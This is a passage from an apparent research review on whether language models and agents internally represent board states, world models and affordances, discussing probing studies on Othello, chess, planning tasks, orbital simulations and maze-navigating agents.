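| Measure | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Games legal throughout, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
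| Games legal throughout, 1% of moves replaced | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Games legal throughout, 10% of moves replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The model trained on random games behaves almost exactly as if it had the true board, which supports the conclusions from probes and edits. The other model does not, even though probes with a hidden layer could predict the state of about 90% of the squares from its activations.

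The first three rows are somewhat unfair to the championship model. It learned to predict what experts play, so it may give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1% even if its internal board is perfect. Its probabilities may also depend on the order of the opening moves because stronger players prefer one order. A preference for good moves doesn't explain the failures in games with replaced moves, because the model's top choice in those failures was illegal. In a game of 60 moves, replacing 1% of them gives about a 45% chance of at least one replacement. Since 34% of the games went wrong, roughly three in four of those with a replacement must have ended in an illegal move.

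It's less clear that the kind of game is responsible, because the championship model was trained on only about 112,000 games and the other on 20 million random ones. Vafa and colleagues' main experiment offers a little evidence on this. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a list of directions. A model trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes scored 0.05 for compression, no better than the 0.10 of a smaller model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. A model trained on 91 million random walks scored 0.50. More data of the same kind didn't seem to help, so the variety of the routes probably matters, as it may in Othello.

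The Manhattan results also show that a successful probe guarantees little about a model's behavior. For the models trained on shortest routes, a linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time, and nearly all of the models' next turns were legal. But when 10% of their turns were replaced with random legal ones, they completed at most 8% of their routes. Their outputs evidently depended on more than the location encoded in their activations. The exact compression scores call for caution, because a single rejected turn counts as a complete failure. Lowering the acceptance threshold from 1% to one in a million raised the random-walk model's compression score to 0.99 but reduced its recall for distinctions to 0.11.

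### Changing the rules

If a model represents the board and not just the legal moves, the same representation should be useful in a game with different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants. In the first, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In the second, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. The third is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

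For the two variants with new rules, researchers trained separate probes for each game, then used the directions from ordinary Othello to edit the model's representation of the board in the variant. This worked nearly as well as using the variant's own directions, so the model doesn't keep a separate board for each game, even when the games have different rules for legal moves. This is some evidence that the model doesn't represent only which moves are legal, since the same arrangement of discs allows different moves under the two sets of rules.

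In the scrambled game, by contrast, the direction for each square was no more similar to its counterpart in the ordinary game than a random direction would be, with a cosine of about 0.03. But after the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other, the cosine rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure. Applying a single rotation to the activations from an ordinary game made the model predict the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model learned an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. The model clearly learned the same geometry for both games, but two separate boards with that geometry could also produce this result, so it's weaker evidence of a shared board than the edits across different rules.

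Some move sequences are legal in two games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues report that a limited part of the model's middle layers determines which rules apply, and that changing the activations there changes which rules the model follows. Reading only the squares from the activations would therefore miss which game's rules apply, and the legal moves depend on that.

### When a move breaks the rules

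Probes can also test whether a model represents the legality of a move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, distinguished three kinds of illegal move in Othello: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. They took games of random legal moves, replaced one move with an illegal one of each kind, and trained linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations at that move. The inputs differed only in the last token and each class was equally common, so a probe could not identify the class from the earlier moves alone or from class frequency.

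The probes separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) and sorted moves into all four classes with 78% accuracy (guessing gives 25%). One kind of illegal move is especially relevant to affordances, because the same move would be legal for the other player on the same board.

Surprisingly, the probes did worst on moves to occupied squares. The four centre squares have no tokens, so a move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier token, and a program could detect every such violation without knowing the rules of Othello. The model's training data contained no repeated tokens, so training may not have made repetition easy for a probe to read. For this class of violation, the probe wasn't simply detecting the easiest pattern in the input.

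The study measured the activations after the illegal move was already in the transcript, so it shows that the activations distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, but not that the model had the list of legal moves available when it made its prediction. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. They also tried to detect violations without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. This was much less reliable. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time.

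### Chess

The research on Othello grew out of earlier work on chess. Li and colleagues credit Toshniwal and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a language model on records of chess games and found that it predicted legal moves accurately and seemed to track the board. Toshniwal and colleagues inferred this tracking from the predicted moves and didn't look for the board in the model's activations. Chawla and colleagues cite Karvonen's 2024 work as evidence that chess models have internal representations like Othello-GPT's.

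These models learned only from games. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) instead tested a general-purpose model, GPT-4o, on 10,000 human games from the website Lichess in *Tracking World States with Language Models*. They gave it the moves and asked it to write the resulting position in a standard notation.

The usual way to score such an answer is to count the correct squares, but that treats all mistakes alike. A board with one king missing can be more than 98% correct and still make no sense as a chess position. Harang and colleagues therefore compared positions by what they call state affordances, meaning the moves they allow. They started from the position that GPT-4o wrote down, generated random sequences of four legal moves, and calculated

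score = share of these sequences that are also legal from the true position

After 5 moves, the average score was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.001 for random boards. After 50 moves, the average score had fallen to 0.015. These scores understate how often individual moves were legal, because one illegal move makes the whole sequence count as a failure. If each move independently had the same chance of being legal, a score of 0.6 would correspond to an 88% chance per move, and a score of 0.015 to a 35% chance.

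This measure captures affordances more directly than counting squares does, but it can miss the effect of omitted pieces. If GPT-4o leaves out a knight, most of the moves available on its board may still be legal on the real one, and the missing knight's own moves are never counted. Harang and colleagues define a second score that would catch this by checking the real board's legal moves against the model's board, but their reported results use the first.

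They also found that GPT-4o's next move was nearly always legal, even though the positions it wrote down became much less accurate in longer games. It may have chosen moves without an accurate board, for example by continuing familiar patterns from the many chess games on the internet. Or its activations may have contained a more accurate board than the one it wrote down. The best models are now much more capable than GPT-4o, but testing any model only on its answers would leave the same ambiguity. Probes and edits like those used on Othello-GPT could help resolve it in models whose activations researchers can access.

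## Do models keep the whole state or only what the next action needs?

A program that predicts legal moves in Othello benefits from representing nearly the whole board, because almost any disc can help make a move legal. Most tasks depend on far fewer facts. To fetch a key from the next room, you need to know where the key is and whether the door is open, but not what is in the kitchen cupboard. If a probe can't find the contents of the cupboard in a model's activations, the model may have lost track of its surroundings, or it may have kept only what the task requires. To tell these apart, researchers need an exact definition of what a task requires.

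### Three ways to simplify a state

Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards, supplies one. A state abstraction sorts environment states into groups and treats all the states in a group as the same. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, applied three kinds of abstraction from this field to language models. To define them, let R(s, a) be the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the total reward for taking action a and then acting as well as possible until the task ends. Each kind of abstraction sets a condition that two states s₁ and s₂ must meet to share a group:

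- A world-preserving abstraction requires that R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) for every action a, and that each action leads to any given group of next states with the same probability from both.
- A value-preserving abstraction requires that Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.
- A best-action abstraction requires only that the same action is best in both states.

If you know only the world-preserving group, you can predict where any series of actions will lead. The value-preserving group lets you compare all the actions available now, but not predict the situation that follows. The best-action group identifies only the best action.

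A small invented task shows what each abstraction discards. A red, a green and a blue box stand in a row, in any order, and you stand at one of them. One box holds a key, and the same box or another holds a coin. You can step left, step right, grab the key or grab the coin. You lose 1 point for each action. If you try something impossible, such as grabbing the coin from a box you aren't at, you lose 3 points and nothing else changes. The task ends when you have the key.

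You can be in 3 places, the key in 3 and the coin in 4 (including your hand), and the colours can be in 6 orders, so the task has 3 × 3 × 4 × 6 = 216 states before you get the key. The colours affect nothing, so a world-preserving abstraction can drop them, which leaves 36 groups of states. The abstraction has to keep the coin's exact location, because that determines whether you could grab the coin after a step to the left.

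For the value-preserving abstraction, suppose you're at the middle box and the key is in the right one. The best plan from here costs 2 points: step right, then grab the key. The values of the four actions are:

- step right: −1 − 1 = −2
- step left: −1 − 3 = −4
- grab the key: −3 − 2 = −5
- grab the coin: −1 − 2 = −3 if the coin is in the middle box, and −3 − 2 = −5 if it isn't

The coin's location matters only for whether the coin is in your box, which leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 groups. The best action depends only on whether the key is to your left, to your right or in your box, so there are three best-action groups.

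| Fact | Full state | World-preserving | Value-preserving | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the colours | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Where the coin is | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Whether the coin is in your box | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| Exact positions of you and the key | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| Whether the key is left, right or here | kept | kept | kept | kept |
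| Number of groups | 216 | 36 | 18 | 3 |

Whether you can grab the coin is an affordance, and the best-action abstraction omits it because grabbing the coin is never the best action. A model could therefore choose perfectly while representing almost nothing about what else it could have done. The value-preserving abstraction keeps this affordance, but only because of the penalty for impossible actions. If an impossible action lost 1 point like any other, trying to grab the coin would waste one turn whether or not the coin was there, and the abstraction would omit the coin entirely. So a representation of how good each action is doesn't always include which actions are possible.

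### What a planning model keeps

Li, Cao and Cheung built a larger task of this kind, called RePlace. The prompt describes a row of containers, the objects in them, the agent's position and a desired arrangement, and the model writes the actions that produce that arrangement. In one example, the agent has just moved to the second of five containers, which holds a creature and a letter but should end up holding only the creature. The next action is therefore to grab the letter.

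To choose that action, a model needs only "letter" and "within reach". To estimate the value of every action, it also needs the agent's position, everything within reach, what the agent is holding and which containers it still has to visit. To predict the future, it needs the contents of all five containers. Only the full state includes the containers' names.

The experiments used Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3, all released in 2023 or 2024 and long since surpassed by newer models. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 13B succeeded on 3% of the tasks in Gripper, the version with containers in a row, and Mistral 7B on 2%. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, they succeeded on 88% and 92%. In Cook, a version with six rooms and ingredients, their success rates rose from about 2% to 85% and 86%.

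For each fact, the researchers trained a probe with one hidden layer on the activations at the last token. They converted the probe's score x into

recovery rate = max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β)

where β is the score for guessing each answer as often as it occurs. The table gives the rates for Gripper, before and after fine-tuning.

| Fact | Coarsest description that needs it | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
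|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | full state | 21% → 18% | 18% → 18% |
| Current contents of all containers | world-preserving | 4% → 8% | 8% → 9% |
| What the agent is holding | value-preserving | 32% → 29% | 31% → 30% |
| The agent's position | value-preserving | 17% → 98% | 59% → 99% |
| Objects within reach | value-preserving | 44% → 91% | 54% → 95% |
| Containers still to visit | value-preserving | 0% → 59% | 10% → 59% |
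| Object to handle next | best action | 12% → 80% | 32% → 83% |
| Direction of that object | best action | 18% → 92% | 46% → 92% |

Recovery from the fine-tuned Llama 2, averaged over the facts each description requires, was 28% for the full state, 30% for the world-preserving abstraction, 71% for the value-preserving one and 86% for the best action. Mistral's averages were almost the same. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that models that do reasonably well at the task tend to keep goal-oriented abstractions and omit most of what they would need to predict how the world changes.

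The high recovery of the best action adds little to what the models' success already shows. The last activations determine the next word, so if a model usually writes the right action, a probe should be able to read it from them. Recovering which objects are within reach is more informative, because these include some the agent should leave alone, such as the creature. Even a probe without a hidden layer recovered 81% of this information from Llama 2. However, its input included products of the activations with a vector for the object, which made it more powerful than an ordinary linear probe.

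But the evidence on affordances is mixed. Fine-tuning didn't make it any easier to recover what the agent is holding, which determines what it can put down. The models still wrote legal actions about 97% of the time. A model doesn't need to represent everything it could put down if it already represents the right object for its next action.

An experiment with colours offers better evidence that the task determines what a model encodes. Colours are irrelevant in ordinary Gripper. In a variant, the agent also had to paint objects, and it couldn't paint an object the colour it already was. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on each version. They then probed each copy for which colours a nearby object did not have, since this determines which painting actions are possible. The probes recovered 38% of this information from the copy trained to paint and none from the other. They recovered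 no more than 2% of the information about the colours of all the objects from either copy.

In another variant, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on plans that included random detours, to see whether this would teach it more about the world. Recovery of the world-preserving facts fell from 31% to 27%.

The contents of the containers remained available at earlier words, where the model could look them up. When Li, Cao and Cheung gave probes only the activations at the words for an object, the probes recovered which container held it 96% of the time, and adding the last token's activations didn't help. For objects within reach, the object's own activations gave only 42%, and adding the last token's raised this to 92%. So only the information about the agent's present position reached the last token. This fits the finding of Tang and colleagues that a model may look up a box's contents only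 when a question requires them.

The recovery rate also uses a low baseline, because it subtracts only what could be predicted from the frequencies of the answers, not what could be predicted from simple features of the prompt. The researchers made no interventions, so they say they can't be sure the models use what the probes found.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) studies summaries that agents keep outside their activations. Learned programs turn an agent's observations into a few stored variables and then discard the text. For a household task of finding an object and putting it somewhere, the programs keep the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is carrying and the stage of the task. For a task of classifying things in a simulated science lab, they keep a small model of the objects and their locations. The amount worth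 keeping evidently varies with the task, but these summaries are explicit text and code, so they don't show whether a current model's activations are similarly selective.

### Boards that allow the same moves

A different way to find out what a model treats as the same is to teach it something new and see how it generalises. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe, though it isn't a probe of activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

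1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict the label from a sequence of moves, using 100 examples.
3. Have this copy predict labels for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.

Suppose two orders of the same opening moves lead to the same board. A model that generalises from boards should give both sequences the same label every time, even if neither was in its examples. Sequences that lead to different boards should get the same label only about half the time. This gives two scores:

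same-state score = share of equal predictions for sequences that lead to the same state

different-state score = 1 − share of equal predictions for sequences that lead to different states

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They applied the test to Othello and to a simpler task, in which an agent on a line of five positions steps left, right or stays put. They tested transformers as well as designs such as the LSTM and Mamba-2, which carry a running summary from one step to the next. The table compares networks that started from random parameters with models pretrained to predict the next move.

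| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, random start | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

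All the pretrained models chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. In the line task, pretraining made every architecture better at treating identical positions alike. In Othello, it did this for most architectures but not for the transformer, and it made every architecture worse at distinguishing different boards.

To find out what the models were using instead, Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different boards by whether both allowed the same next moves. The pretrained transformer's different-state score was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they weren't. On the line, where the three middle positions all allow every action, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. They also fine-tuned models to write out the whole board. Even when the board was wrong, the moves it allowed were often exactly right. Vafa and colleagues infer that the models recover enough of the board to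 calculate the legal moves, and that the models group together boards with the same legal moves.

The transformer only partly groups boards by their legal moves. Its score for boards with the same legal moves was 0.46, but would have been close to 0 if it had generalised from legal moves alone.

Overall similarity between boards could also explain the result. Each board gets its own random label, so a model can score perfectly only if it treats two boards that differ in a single disc as unrelated. A model that represents all 64 squares accurately might not do this, because it would represent both boards in mostly the same way. Boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs than other boards do, so a model could seem to group boards by legal moves when it was responding to overall similarity. Comparing pairs that differ in the same number of discs would separate these explanations.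 For the wrong boards, a useful baseline would be how often randomly changing the same number of discs leaves the legal moves unchanged.

An untrained network can have a high different-state score without representing boards well, because a network that reacts arbitrarily to every sequence separates sequences whether they lead to different boards or the same one. An untrained recurrent network of the simplest kind scored 0.99 for different boards and 0.23 for the same board. The balance between the two scores also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. When Vafa and colleagues used 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's different-state score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and its same-state score fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

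### Do the legal moves give the board away?

Li, Cao and Cheung had interpreted the Othello research very differently. They wrote that most of the current board can be recovered from the legal moves, so successful probes of the board may show only that a model represents which moves are legal. If this were right, Vafa and colleagues would have had almost no different boards with the same legal moves to study.

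Part of the conflict arises because representing most of a board is different from representing all of it. Two boards that differ in one disc match on 98% of their squares and may well allow the same moves. The choice of games also matters. Vafa and colleagues used 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, so that a model couldn't identify a board just from which moves had occurred. After all ten moves, the same squares are full in every game, and the boards can differ only in the colours of their discs. Boards with the same legal moves are probably much more common in such a set than among unrelated games.

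Legal moves can't reveal most of the Othello board throughout a game. With k empty squares, there are at most 2^k different sets of legal moves, so ten empty squares allow at most 1,024. The other 54 squares hold discs that could each be either colour. For example, if only the corner A1 is empty, B1 belongs to the opponent and C1 to the player about to move, then A1 is legal whatever the colours of the other 61 discs. Some of these arrangements can't arise in a real game, but a great many positions still share the same single legal move.

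The board determines the legal moves, so a model can compute the board as a step towards finding them, and a disc that doesn't affect the legal moves now may affect them a few moves later. Linear probes also recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations almost perfectly, which would be very hard to explain if the activations held only the legal moves. Li, Cao and Cheung's broader point still holds, though. Othello itself gives a model a reason to compute the board, so the result doesn't show that models represent facts that no prediction requires.

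A model can thus represent the board and still generalise partly according to which moves are legal when it learns something new. The probes measure what the activations contain before fine-tuning, while the test by Vafa and colleagues measures which features the model relies on when it learns from a small amount of further training.

### What learning a new task reveals

Vafa and colleagues intended this difference. They argue that how such models learn matters because people use them as a starting point for new tasks. But a model's failure to generalise from the board doesn't show that it lacks a representation of the board.

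Some of their other results suggest that it isn't. They fine-tuned the Othello models to judge which colour has more discs on the board, a question that has a real answer, unlike the random labels. The transformer reached 96% accuracy with pretraining and 75% without it. When the question was whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, it reached 97% with pretraining and 86% without. Pretraining on moves made facts about the board easier to learn, though a model can answer both questions correctly without getting every disc right.

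The same dispute has arisen over models trained on planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The model's force predictions were poor, and when they searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure found Newton's law when they predicted the forces from the true masses, positions and velocities.

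Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated this experiment and also examined the activations before any fine-tuning. They measured the correlation between predicted and true forces in 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model's activations | 0.91 |
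| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

The model had evidently computed much of what determines the force before fine-tuning damaged that information. Internò and colleagues found that speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while mass did not. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, unlike in pretraining. A shortcut can fit data this narrow but fail on other stars. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may therefore come from the choice of examples rather than from fine-tuning itself.

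Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have represented more of the state than it did. For simulated supernova explosions, the networks that Internò and colleagues tested predicted the next step badly, and linear probes' estimates of the internal energy had correlations of about 0.2 or less with the true values. Fine-tuning the whole network gave a correlation of 0.71, but the network had probably learned to estimate the energy during the fine-tuning. Researchers can check for this by fine-tuning an untrained network in the same way, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello.

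Force depends largely on distance, and the transformer could represent distance for reasons other than calculating force. A correlation of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that it predicts orbits by calculating forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why forces didn't emerge in the original model. According to Internò and colleagues, it found that transformers do learn Newtonian physics when their training includes noise, treats positions as continuous quantities and limits the model to the most recent positions.

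Similar doubts apply to structures that a model encounters only in its prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes one study in which longer prompts made a model's representations reorganise to match such a structure. It also describes a second study's argument that the model may not be able to use these representations for later predictions. A test of learning or use therefore gives good evidence of what a model can do with its representations, but gives evidence of what they contain mainly when the model passes and an untrained control fails.

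### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of the claim that any agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design. They use "world model" to mean estimates of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that an action a in state s leads to state s′. This differs from a representation of the current state, such as the position on an Othello board.

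The proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. Here is a simplified example. A sticky drawer opens with an unknown probability p each time someone pulls it, and the agent must choose between two goals before pulling it 100 times:

- press the red button, then have the drawer open at most k times
- press the blue button, then have it open more than k times

As k increases, a competent agent switches from pressing blue to pressing red when k is close to 100p. If it switches at k = 70, p must be about 0.7. You can estimate p this way by offering the agent a series of choices, without looking inside it.

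The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must have at least two actions and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. It must also be competent. For every goal made of up to n successive steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P with

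|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. The choices of an agent that can handle longer goals must therefore reflect a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its choices put no limits on any of the probabilities. Such a choice reveals which of two actions is more likely to work, but not whether their chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. A model that predicts only the best next action for one task therefore needs no world model in this sense.

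Few real agents are competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't observe everything. This brings it closer to the situation of language models, which seldom have a full description of their surroundings. The paper also shows that goals combining only two different subgoals are enough for the theorem to hold.

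The theorem shows that someone could calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices, which Richens and colleagues distinguish from the agent using them to plan. It doesn't show that a given network stores the probabilities in any particular place, or that a linear probe could find them. Pimentel and colleagues identified a similar limitation for activations, which contain whatever the text determines but don't necessarily make it easy to use.

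In RePlace, actions always have the same effects, so every P is 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero. If an agent met all the assumptions, its choices would be enough to work out exactly what each action does. The fine-tuned models don't meet them, because 88% success on average doesn't guarantee good performance on every goal. Even if they did, that would be consistent with the poor recovery of the containers' contents from the last token, because the rules for how actions change things could be in the model's parameters and the current contents in the activations at earlier words. Li, Cao and Cheung probed for facts about the current situation, not for the rules, so their results are weak evidence about whether a model has learned the rules.

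Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, adapt the theorem to agents that are competent only with some actions. They count an action as afforded in a situation if what the agent intends is close enough to what would really happen:

distance(intended result, actual result) ≤ ζ

If a robot's hand is next to a block, the environment allows the "pick up" action because running that routine puts the block in the hand. With the hand across the room, the same routine would grasp nothing.

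Suppose an agent plans well with its afforded actions. For tasks of up to n steps, its chance of success falls short of the best possible by more than ζ with a probability below δ, and its failures on different tasks are independent. Its choices then determine a partial world model, which covers only the afforded actions, and

P(error ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

where φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))), ρ = 2 √(δ(1 − δ)), and ε is any extra error above φ. With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.055. The chance that an estimate is wrong by more than about 0.105 is then at most 3%.

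The theorem guarantees only partial knowledge of the environment, but an agent that knew everything about its environment would also satisfy it. It therefore doesn't show that capable agents represent affordances and leave out the rest. The proof also assumes a specification of which actions count as afforded, so it doesn't show that the agent itself represents the difference between these actions and others.

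Concentrating on afforded actions can still be useful in practice. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model predict the results of a simulated robot's actions, so that a search program could plan how to gather three blocks together. When the program considered all actions, it never found a successful plan within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first listed the actions it judged possible, the program needed 2.75 simulations on average, and with a perfect list it needed 2.5. These averages come from only four runs, and the language model wrote its list because a prompt asked for one. The experiment didn't examine the model's activations, so it doesn't show whether a model narrows its options this way without a prompt.

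## Do language model agents act on what their activations contain?

In the RePlace task, probes on a fine-tuned model's activations could identify which objects were within reach, but nobody tested whether the model used this information to choose its actions. Studying agents' mistakes is a better way to find out. If an agent walks into a wall, researchers can check whether its activations already indicated that the way was blocked.

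### A blurred map of a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in mazes drawn as text. Each cell is shown as a symbol for a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. At every step the model receives the whole grid, writes out its reasoning and chooses up, down, left or right. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and 87% of the model's moves were optimal, averaged over the five sizes.

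Some mazes also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an association from training influenced its actions even when the key was useless.

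Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at three tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it. They trained a probe to predict what was in a cell of the maze from these activations and the cell's coordinates. Applying the probe to every cell produces a map. A probe with a hidden layer got roughly 70% to 75% of the cells right. Its map was blurred, because it often labelled several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, but its best guess for the position of either was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes. It was worse at finding walls. The probe may get some cells right from their coordinates alone, since the outer cells in the printed examples are all walls. The paper doesn't report how accurate a probe would be if it were given only the coordinates.

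A linear probe managed only 39%, from which they infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But this probe could not have worked. For a cell in column x and row y, its score for "agent" is

score = w · h + a·x + b·y + c

where h is the activation vector and w, a, b and c are fixed after training. The term w · h is the same for every cell in a maze, so the probe ranks the cells in the same order in every maze, whatever the activations contain. It would fail even if two of the activations were simply the agent's column and row. A linear probe trained to predict the column and row directly would be a fairer test.

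After the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. A decoder trained to predict the next ten moves at once predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after. Activations from before the reasoning were more useful for predicting runs of five or more moves, though the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because a path that has gone to the right often continues in that direction.

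Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the information in the model's activations from the layout of the maze towards the immediate action. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. Probes' accuracy at identifying which of five kinds of situation the model faced fell from 51% before reasoning to 34% after, while the decision became readable only late. You'd expect this pattern if the last tokens keep only the information needed for the next action.

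Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the agent's moves suited the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map, and 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded one. They attribute many of the agent's failures to an inaccurate internal map. But the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a wrong move will often be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. For example, if the goal lies diagonally across open space, two of the four moves are optimal. Testing the wrong moves on maps with similar errors, taken from unrelated decisions, would show how often such chance matches occur.

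The moves also fitted the real maze (87%) better than the decoded map (82.5%). Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze 61% of the time in the largest mazes and 87% of the time in the smallest. The model must therefore have used more accurate information than the probe found. It could get this from the activations at the grid's tokens, which remain available while it reasons.

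In a preliminary experiment, they swapped activations between two versions of a maze that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that different moves were best. Replacing the activations at a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. The effect at the grid's tokens isn't surprising, because replacing everything the model has computed there amounts to giving it the other maze.

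### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how well an agent's actions fit the information in its activations. They used the same model in a single 9-by-9 maze, where the agent had to collect a key to get through a locked door. The data cover 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. At each decision, the model received the current grid and was told whether it had the key, but it received no record of earlier moves. For comparison, they also made it choose an action before reasoning.

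They needed two estimates. For what they call the agent's belief, probes assign a probability to each possible state, meaning the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. For its preferences, they worked backwards from the actions it chose, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They looked for a value g for each state such that the model tends to move into states with high values:

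P(action a in state s) is proportional to exp(g(state after a))

The value is a weighted sum of the activations that go with a state. The belief-action gap is the value that the chosen action is expected to lose, compared with the best single action under the decoded belief:

R = max over a of E[g(state after a)] − E[g(state after the chosen action)]

Here E is the average over all possible current states, weighted by the probabilities from the probes.

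As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is in the cell to the left of the key and a 30% chance that it is in the cell below the key. Having the key is worth 6, being one step away is worth 4, and being two steps away is worth 2. The left cell has a wall above it, the lower cell has a wall to its right, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

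| Action | If left of the key (70%) | If below the key (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Up | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Left or down | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

If the agent goes up, the gap is 5.4 − 4.6 = 0.8. An agent that knew its position could always get 6, so knowing it would be worth I = 6 − 5.4 = 0.6. Okcu and colleagues call the sum of the gap and I, here 1.4, the expected regret. The gap measures how well an action fits the decoded belief, so it doesn't depend on where the agent really is. If the agent is below the key, going up was the best possible move, but the gap is still 0.8.

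The table gives the main results. The decoding accuracies are for states the probes were not trained on, and the other figures are averages over all decisions.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
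| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |

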